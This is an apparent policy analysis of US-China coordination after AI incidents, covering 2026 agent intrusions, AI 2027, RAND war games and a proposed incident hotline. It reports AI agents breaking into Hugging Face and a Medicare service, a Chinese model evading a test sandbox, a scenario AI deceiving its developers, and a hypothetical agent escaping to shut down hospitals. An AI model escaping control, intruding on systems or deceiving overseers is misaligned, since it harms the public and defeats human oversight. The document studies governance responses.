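His statement about attacks is wrong if he meant it literally, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. He may have meant only attacks by hostile people, which American officials do blame on Chinese tools. Either way, he treated greater danger from AI as a reason to develop it faster. The earlier model predicts this response when an incident makes the prize look bigger.

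Other decisions went in the same direction. In early September, American officials urged the G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. On 30 September, five days after the summit deal, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The November rule on remote access tightened the chip controls three days before Trump met Xi. These steps show that the incidents did not stop Washington from racing, but they don't prove that the incidents made it race harder, because the administration had its own reasons for each step.

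Some American officials also rejected the idea that greater danger should lead to limits. David Sacks compared AI with the nuclear rivalry and concluded that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the new dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The reports on the July attack don't contradict either view, because the attack provides much evidence about whether agents can escape but almost none about whether China would keep a promise.

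Chinese officials responded with warnings about both AI safety and foreign rivals. On 1 September Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator said that recent incidents at several tech giants had highlighted the risk of losing control of advanced models. She also listed "technological hegemony" among the main security challenges and accused some countries of using export controls and misleading tests to hold others back (Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*). Two weeks later Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security, which could mean better safeguards, better Chinese models or both.

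### An American accident, seen from China

The summer's attacks did limited harm, and every identified source was an American model. Chinese readers could therefore see the attacks as proof that AI is dangerous or that American companies are careless. State media offered both interpretations, and sometimes a third that was more flattering to China.

Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to examine the intrusion after American models' safeguards blocked requests that contained details of an attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treated this as a sign of how closely the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. People's Daily Online's *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026) compared the attack to the film "The Terminator" and said in its headline that Chinese AI had helped to resolve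 it. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day".

A Hugging Face employee told CNBC that the model had helped contain the attack very quickly, but ChinaTalk doubts this, and later reports suggest that the model mostly helped investigators work out what had happened. Dillon's research found that people take fewer precautions when they see a near miss as a disaster that somebody averted, so a Chinese official who believed the headlines might conclude that China needed to export more open models rather than restrain its own developers.

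Chinese specialists were more worried. A newspaper published by China's science ministry ran a neutral, fairly technical account that raised the question of how to stop many agents from amplifying a risk by working together. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating every agent as a potential insider threat and using AI to fight AI. The co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360 stressed that an agent never tires, so it can fail ten thousand times and still break in once. He wanted hard limits on what agents can reach and stricter disclosure of incidents. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, said the attack had exposed a fault line in the governance of AI security.

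OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the July attack in Chinese as well as English, so these readers did not have to rely on a government hotline for the facts. Washington and Beijing had much the same account, and each could know that the other had it. In the earlier model, such shared knowledge makes restraint easier if both sides also think the risk is high enough. Here that knowledge produced a warning line at most, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. An accident inside a military laboratory would be different, because nobody would publish a report on it for both countries to read.

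It is less clear whether Beijing thinks the risk is high enough. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese officials expect the threat to reach them but don't yet feel much urgency. It cites Chan, who draws a comparison with climate policy and thinks China acted seriously on climate only after it became a domestic priority. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back. People who think this way see an American accident mainly as evidence of how far ahead American companies are.

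This seems to be changing. In September China published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which warns that AI's self-accelerating development could exceed human control. Officials have also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first (The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). The May guidelines pointed towards such rules before the Hugging Face attack, but Wang's remarks suggest the attack strengthened the case for them.

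China had a small warning of its own in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the restrictions of a British AI Security Institute testing environment. The incident did not cause a public crisis there. If a Chinese agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing's reaction would be a much better test of whether it responds to danger in general or only to American mistakes.

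## Whether scenarios, forecasts and exercises change governments

Governments could think through a serious AI incident before one happens. A scenario describes the incident in detail, a forecast estimates its likelihood or date, and an exercise has people practice responding to it. If these methods persuaded leaders to act, the United States and China could get much of the benefit of a real incident without the damage.

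The argument for scenarios is that they make an abstract danger concrete. An official who hears that there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI has no specific decision to make. A story can include a company, a month, an alarming test result and a minister who puts off reading it. Because the events come in order, the reader can look for the last moment when somebody could have stopped them and ask who would have had the authority to do so.

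The same detail makes a scenario a poor prediction. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has an 11 percent chance of coming true.

A scenario's influence is also easy to overrate, because its fame is easier to see than its effect on policy. A leader may read a warning without believing it, or believe it and change nothing. A scenario changes policy only if it leads a leader to make a decision he or she would not otherwise have made, and an agreement between the United States and China would require that in both governments.

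### What Reagan and Gorbachev took from the warnings of 1983

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Ronald Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That conclusion fitted his arms build-up as well as his later arms control, and he had already hated nuclear weapons for years. According to a popular story, Reagan later sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in his agreements with Moscow, but Meyer has called this a myth.

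That autumn, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze the interiors of continents in summer, an effect they called nuclear winter. Soviet scientists got similar results from their own climate model. Reagan mentioned the idea in a 1985 interview with The New York Times, reasoning that if one volcano could cause a year without a summer, a nuclear war would do far worse. In 2000, Mikhail Gorbachev said that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

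Historians disagree about how much weight to give these remarks. Gorbachev was speaking long after the event, and he had economic reasons to end the arms race. Lawrence Badash's history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) found that nuclear winter research had little direct effect on American policy. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for Reagan's planned missile defences. Scientists also disagreed about the danger. Sagan wanted to cut arsenals below the threshold for triggering a nuclear winter, which he put at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, but other modellers soon predicted much milder cooling. Later experiments on uncertain thresholds suggest that a disputed number would have been a weak basis for a deal.

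The clearest example of a scenario changing government policy is the thriller *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it in June 1983 and, according to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after seeing the film, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. His own staff could check the danger and he could order a remedy without Soviet agreement, but neither condition would hold for a limit on frontier AI.

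### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. In autumn 2027, the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

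The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is only about two months behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee shuts the system down, takes computing power from rival American companies and rebuilds a version that people can control. The United States and China later make a deal, but their AIs negotiate it and the Chinese AI betrays its government. The slowdown therefore depends more on an American lead than on diplomacy. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

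They also report that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. One of its creators, Daniel Kokotajlo, had discussed it with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). In an interview later that month, Vance told Douthat he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

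Some readers took this answer as proof that *AI 2027* had failed, while others were encouraged that a vice-president had not dismissed a pause. We don't know what Vance thought before he read *AI 2027*, so we can't tell whether it changed his mind. Two months later the administration's AI Action Plan still aimed to win the race, so policy had not visibly changed.

The capabilities of a real model seem to have affected Vance more. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, he told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models might disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. "We all need to work together on this," he said. The order on testing models before release followed in June. Perhaps *AI 2027* had prepared him to take Mythos seriously, but he was worried about hackers, not about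 an AI seizing power. His unease in September was different, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) connects it with people treating AI as a person and with particular uses of it.

The year in the title became a problem when Kokotajlo later moved his expected date back. The critic Gary Marcus, who had always considered the scenario a work of fiction, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was annoyed. An official who has felt misled once may not read the next warning. Still, a missed date is a poor reason to dismiss the process the scenario describes, since Amodei now says that AI systems are helping to build their successors.

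The AI Futures Project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on safety. It gives officials a plan to propose, which *AI 2027* largely did not, but no government has adopted it.

### A forecast that argued for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same forecast. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to build it first, guard its laboratories against Chinese spies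 and eventually run the work as a government project.

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be difficult to control, and he wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that developers would have time to work on the problem. He also thought Washington could offer China a deal from a position of strength. But a reader in Beijing would see his proposal as a plan for American dominance, even though he promised caution.

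Aschenbrenner's essay had politically connected readers. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024, and two months later a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission's proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but its members were already studying competition with China and could have reached it independently. The evidence that his essay influenced Washington is at least as strong as the evidence that *AI 2027* did. It was also easier to promote racing to officials who already wanted to stay ahead.

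### The warnings at the United Nations

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, warned the UN Security Council about AI. Amodei called for common testing standards, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman asked for secure channels for governments and companies to report incidents quickly. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

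The audience was unusually senior, but neither superpower changed its position. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger rules, emergency response and cooperation across borders, much as Xi had in July. Altman and Amodei asked for incident reporting, but the two governments were already discussing their own incident channel.

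The executives also had a credibility problem. Both said their companies would slow down if necessary, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week or so since the executives called for pacing frontier AI development. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Officials who distrust the industry could reasonably ask why they should sign a treaty before the companies make better choices.

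### What Chinese leaders read

Gorbachev had evidence on nuclear winter from Soviet scientists as well as American ones. A Chinese leader would probably give more weight to Chinese experts than to an American story in which China steals an AI model and loses.

There is no public sign that a senior Chinese leader has read *AI 2027* or been influenced by a Chinese equivalent. The closest thing to a route for such work to reach them is the Politburo's study session, where an expert lectures the party's top officials. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI scientist from Xi'an, gave the lecture on AI. Xi said afterwards that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, but much of the official account was about making China self-reliant in the technology. The lecture is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included anything like a scenario.

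Earlier evidence suggests that AI demonstrations impress China's leaders but don't always make them more cautious. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times that the match profoundly affected Chinese politicians. The next year the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

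American essays can also mean something quite different to Chinese readers. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about its American host's visit, discusses Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. To readers with the "century of humiliation" in mind, when foreign powers dominated China, the essay's plan for a coalition of democracies sounds like "they're trying to do it again". The host also says that nobody he met in China talked about a race. That is one visitor's impression, and he did not report meeting the officials who would decide. But it suggests that a scenario meant to frighten both governments could mainly make China's government afraid of the United States.

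### What happens when officials play

Exercises, unlike essays, make people choose. RAND has run two-hour exercises in which players act as the president's senior national security advisers on the "day after" an AI crisis. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

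The exercise that bears most directly on China is Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. They ran it four times from spring 2025 with 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest mostly RAND analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players debate a response. The story then jumps forward a week, and they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories around the world.

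What the players wanted to do about China depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

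The players thought the responses to an attack by China and to one by a rogue AI were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close help. The same deaths could therefore lead to war preparations or to cooperation, which supports the view that a frightening incident helps coordination only if both governments can establish its cause. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive options. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

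Smith and colleagues recorded what the players discussed but did not record their beliefs before and after the exercise or what they did when they returned to work. RAND had also chosen many of the players for their interest in AI. Everyone played an American, so the exercise didn't test whether Beijing would have accepted a request for help.

RAND has also run exercises on other dangers. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, helped to host a full-day exercise in spring 2025. This involved the government more directly than reading a report would, but the result was a recommendation, in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, that governments start assessing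 the most challenging scenarios immediately.

Intelligence Rising, a game by academics, includes China as a player. A game lasts four or five hours and usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

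A review of 43 games of Intelligence Rising by its facilitators found that players tend to hoard chips, data and researchers. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it, and made the simulated world less stable. But the moderator's rules determine how a chip ban affects the odds of an invasion. The designers also built the game around a race, and one of their aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so players were unlikely to come away thinking that racing was safe.

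### From the game to the office

Games are weak evidence of what leaders will choose. A player who recommends calling Beijing has no voters, donors or rival colleagues to worry about, and can't lose a job over it. Real advisers also serve a particular president, and Trump's might privately agree with everything the RAND players said but never suggest it to him.

Exercises can show where a government will struggle. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Officials were confused about who was in charge, and states couldn't get enough supplies. The government had not fixed either problem when COVID-19 arrived the following year, and both came back. RAND uses its games in a similar way, to look for gaps in knowledge, tools and plans. It would want many more runs before judging which policy is best.

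Sometimes the players in an exercise are the people who would make the real decisions. In June 1983 defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part in Proud Prophet, a secret war game that used actual American plans. Paul Bracken, a scholar who also took part, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that a limited war in the game became a general one with half a billion dead, and that officials afterwards dropped some of their ideas about limited nuclear strikes. His account makes Proud Prophet the strongest case of an exercise changing policy, though the evidence is largely his own judgement. The game changed American plans but did not produce an agreement with Moscow.

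### Do scenarios only persuade the worried?

Much of the evidence supports sceptics who say that people see in a scenario what they already believed. Reagan saw a reason for deterrence in *The Day After*, the Pentagon saw a reason for missile defence in nuclear winter, and Vance responded to *AI 2027* by voicing his fear of China. People who think a scenario is absurd also rarely take part in an exercise about it.

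Scenarios, like some incidents, can also make winning the AI race look more valuable. A writer who explains why superintelligence could kill everyone has to explain how powerful it would be, and a general may remember the power better than the danger. RAND's mathematical study of the race treats each country's choice as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks, so a scenario that raises both may not make either country hold back.

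Defenders of scenarios can accept all this and still argue that scenarios help later, when officials need to make sense of an event quickly. Chorev and Predd (2025) observe in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take.

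A story can help people understand something they meet later, as happened with the Moscow-Washington hotline. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the Pentagon, credited *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an accidental nuclear war, with making officials more aware that the superpowers needed a direct line. The Cuban missile crisis then made the need obvious. Similarly, after a briefing on America's real nuclear war plan in autumn 1983, Reagan noted that the sequence of events resembled *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that he had already seen.

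A story can also lead officials to misread events. In 1981 the Soviet leadership ordered its spies to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad reported signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them, and this helped make Able Archer more dangerous. An American team that has rehearsed only Chinese cyberattacks might likewise blame Beijing for an attack by a runaway AI agent. Robot Insurgency partly guards against this by hiding the attacker's identity at first. But no player has to decide how China would respond when the American players prepare for a possible war.

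## What can be prepared before a serious incident

The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September should let officials in Washington and Beijing call each other in a crisis. Ten weeks later, neither government has said publicly which events would justify a call, who would make or answer it, or what should happen afterwards. If preparation determines whether an incident makes coordination easier, these gaps could prevent the next one from doing so.

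### What the channel still lacks

The Shenzhen summit produced no public answers to these questions, though officials may have settled more in private. The most detailed public design so far is Karson and Koh's provisional one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which previews research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

The most basic gap is the lack of an agreed threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo, the consultant who expects the trigger to be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, would set the threshold fairly low. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that seriously harm people, property or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Karson and Koh would count an event only if an AI system endangers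 life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. The table applies each description to four events.

| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's | Karson and Koh's |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a foreign website but does little damage | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and it spreads | Not by itself | Only once it does harm | Yes |
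| A model slowly becomes less reliable | No | Only if the harm is serious | No |

A low threshold for using the hotline would give officials practice, but they might miss a serious alert among trivial ones. Raising the threshold would reduce that risk, but officials might then face a serious incident without ever having used the line. The governments could avoid this choice by letting technical staff exchange messages about small incidents and reserving urgent calls for large ones.

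Proposals for a channel to report AI incidents also differ, or are unclear, on whether it would cover hostile acts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Karson and Koh would include attacks by criminals and terrorists but handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere, because a government is unlikely to give notice of its own attack.

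Triolo thinks each end of a line between the two governments would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from CAISI, which tests AI models for the government, and that China's foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese end. They prefer civilian agencies because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. The State Department already hosts the American end of a line for exchanging nuclear notifications with Moscow, but the Treasury, which leads the existing dialogue with China, has no comparable experience.

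Neither government can report an incident that its companies don't disclose. Triolo therefore proposes that each country first require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then agree on a threshold for telling the other. Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but would start building a channel between the governments anyway, because it will take time and the risks are growing. Their approach seems better, as long as nobody takes a lack of reports to mean that there were no incidents.

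Triolo also expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A standard form would help, because officials could decide in advance which facts to share. Karson and Koh point to several existing templates, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

### A hospital network goes down

These gaps could combine in a single incident. Suppose an American company is training an agent to find weaknesses in software. The agent escapes from its test environment and disables a network shared by twelve hospitals in a Chinese city, where it is 2 a.m. on a Saturday in December. It is 10 a.m. on Friday at the company's office in San Francisco and 1 p.m. in Washington.

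In the first hour, doctors lose access to patient records and ambulances go to other hospitals. The hospitals suspect criminals who want a ransom. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cyber incident, so Beijing may know of the failure before anyone in the United States does. The company is running thousands of agents and has not noticed anything wrong.

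In the third hour, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States, but they can't tell whether a company, a criminal or an intelligence agency is using them. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models. In this case China, the victim, learns of the incident first, so the channel must also let Beijing ask questions. Someone in Beijing must be willing to admit that the hospitals are down and reveal how much the investigators can see.

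At hour five, an engineer in San Francisco notices the traffic and stops the agent. The company's lawyers want to establish the facts before telling anyone. In July, OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended. California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it does not require them to tell whichever federal office would call Beijing.

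**Hour eight.** The company tells CAISI at 9 p.m. on Friday, Washington time. CAISI's engineers believe the company, but they have no authority to call a foreign government. The Treasury, the State Department and the White House all want to approve the message. The National Security Agency (NSA) might object because the agent used a software flaw that the NSA would rather keep secret. The call could easily stall here because each office has a reason to wait and no deadline.

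Suppose the call goes through twelve hours after the network failed. It is Saturday afternoon in China, a patient may have died, and people online are already blaming the United States. Twelve hours would still be quick by current standards. According to Karson and Koh, the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice, so a call requested when the network failed would still be a day and a half away.

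It is also unclear who should join the call. Sisson thinks it should quickly reach both presidents if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A hospital network might or might not qualify. A sensible rule would be to start with technical staff and bring in the presidents if either side still can't rule out an attack after a few hours, or if armed forces start to react.

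### What the caller can say

Much of what the hospitals need would reveal little about the model:

- when the agent got out, and whether it has stopped
- the addresses of the servers it used
- which machines it entered and what it changed
- how to reach an engineer who can answer questions

The caller could withhold the model itself, its training methods and other test results. OpenAI's public account of the Medicare case shows that this is possible. According to EconoTimes, the company named the service its model had entered, said this happened during an internal exercise in June, and said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

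Deciding whether to disclose the software flaw is harder. The hospitals can't safely restart until they fix it, but anyone who learns of it can use it against others. Officials would struggle to settle this during the emergency. They could decide beforehand that the caller must disclose any flaw that is endangering patients, even if an intelligence agency objects.

### How Beijing could tell an accident from an attack

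The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that either government would know how to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A promise alone would not be enough, because an attacker would make the same promise.

Some evidence would be harder to fake. The Americans could list infected machines that Chinese investigators had not yet found, since an attacker would want to keep those machines hidden. They could also share the agent's activity records, which investigators could compare with the hospitals' records. It would help if the agent had also damaged American computers. If the traffic stopped when the company said it had shut the agent down, Beijing would know that the company had identified the right system, but not that the escape was accidental.

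The timing of the call is evidence too. Suppose Beijing at first thinks an attack and an accident equally likely, and expects a prompt, detailed call after 60 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks. If the call comes, the probability of an attack falls from 50 percent to about 14 percent. If it doesn't, the probability rises to about 69 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a danger in announcing a channel before companies have to report incidents. Once Beijing expects a call, it will treat silence as evidence of an attack, even if Washington is silent only because the company hasn't reported the incident.

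Many Chinese AI models are open, so a criminal in a third country could run one on rented servers and use it to disable an American hospital. The developer might not know about the attack, and Beijing would have no incident of its own to report. Beijing could still help by explaining how the model behaves, but American officials might mistake its lack of information about the attack for a refusal to cooperate.

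### After the call

A good call might prevent a clash without leading to any agreement on AI. To reach an agreement, the two governments would need a proposal that addresses what went wrong. In the hospital case, it might be a shared rule that developers train hacking agents only on computers with no route to the public internet, and that outside evaluators check the isolation.

Such a rule would be easier to draft before an incident, when neither government knows whose model will cause it. Afterwards, the country responsible will want to disclose little, while the victim will want a full account. The advantage of drafting early is limited, because the agents behind the summer's known attacks were American and Washington may already expect to be the one that has to disclose.

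Preparation helps more when both governments want to act but would otherwise spend months deciding how. It can't replace willingness to agree, which best distinguished the successes from the failures in the historical cases.

### Proposals for getting ready

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, would put the channel inside a standing dialogue. Members would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. The dialogue is modelled on the 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The dialogue would include industry representatives, which might shorten the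 delay between hour five and hour eight.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, makes a similar case for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published as the September summit ended. An engineer who has exchanged test messages with a counterpart every week will know who is calling and whether the message looks normal. Karson and Koh want the channel used routinely for the same reason.

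Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks, and only the first has clearly got anywhere.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in principle, with no public sign that it works |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing AI development | None published |
| A working group on testing and the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting | A regular AI dialogue exists, but neither government has said that it will discuss pace |
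| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A presidents' statement on loss of control | None issued jointly |

The shared definition would do the most to make both countries show restraint after an incident. If Washington and Beijing agreed in advance that, for example, an agent copying itself to servers in several countries would require a pause in certain training, they would not have to argue afterward about what the event meant. But each would still have to believe that the other had paused, so this proposal requires verification, which a telephone line does not.

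The Center for American Progress also wanted American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. This would serve as a rehearsal. Before an emergency, American officials would learn what the Chinese side asks and which questions their own agencies refuse to answer.

RAND's contingency frameworks of May 2026 concern preparation within the United States. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), they assume that keeping open the option of future engagement with China serves American interests, and they propose five lines of effort for doing so. This approach suits a period when leaders won't agree to much, because the United States can plan without China's consent. But it can't produce a shared threshold, which requires both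 governments.

Few of the basic ideas are new. In 2023 OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The proceedings, by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, cover steps including crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint exercises. Governments had these suggestions more than three years before Trump and Xi agreed to establish a channel.

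### Objections to relying on a channel

Beijing might not answer a call in a crisis. It declined one after the balloon incident of 2023, and Karson and Koh report that calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A hotline that civilians host and both sides use regularly may be less likely to go unanswered, but Chinese leaders could still order their staff not to pick up. American planners should therefore have a second route, such as direct contact between the two countries' cyber emergency teams, and should send the technical facts without waiting for a conversation.

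A government could also attack a hospital, blame a runaway agent and use the call to delay retaliation. In the earlier calculation, if attackers called as promptly and convincingly as innocent governments did, a call would leave Beijing's estimate at 50 percent. Checkable details and a review afterwards would make lying riskier but would not stop a state that planned its deception well, so neither side should lower its defences because of a call.

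The announcement may also satisfy leaders who should be doing more. Asia Society warns that an endorsement by two presidents without capable agencies behind it produces "a channel rather than a process". A president who can point to a hotline may feel less pressure to make companies report incidents, even though the hotline depends on those reports.

Plans that officials draft before an incident may not fit it either. The hospital case involves one company, one victim and an agent that an engineer can switch off. A real incident might involve agents built on models from both countries, or one that has copied itself beyond its developer's reach. One incident might also lead to others. In an analysis of military crises, Brookings points out that states may retaliate with AI-enabled weapons, which creates further chances for a system to fail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington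 think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that they should be developed before a disaster happens.

This is a good reason not to write a detailed script, but contact lists, deadlines and limits on what staff may disclose would be useful in very different incidents. A joint exercise could test them if the organisers kept the incident secret from the players and changed it halfway through.

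### An early sign that the channel works

Published contact names, a threshold for warnings and regular test calls would be encouraging, but governments can arrange these and still stay silent about an embarrassing incident. A better sign would be if one government voluntarily reported a small incident that the other had not discovered, and got a useful technical reply within hours. That would mean the first had given up a chance to hide a mistake and the second a chance to exploit it.

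The warning would mean most when relations were bad, for example if the tariff truce lapsed on 10 January. The public might not hear of it for months, because the two governments could have good reasons to keep the details private. They could still confirm that they had exchanged a warning and reviewed it together, without saying whose model was at fault.
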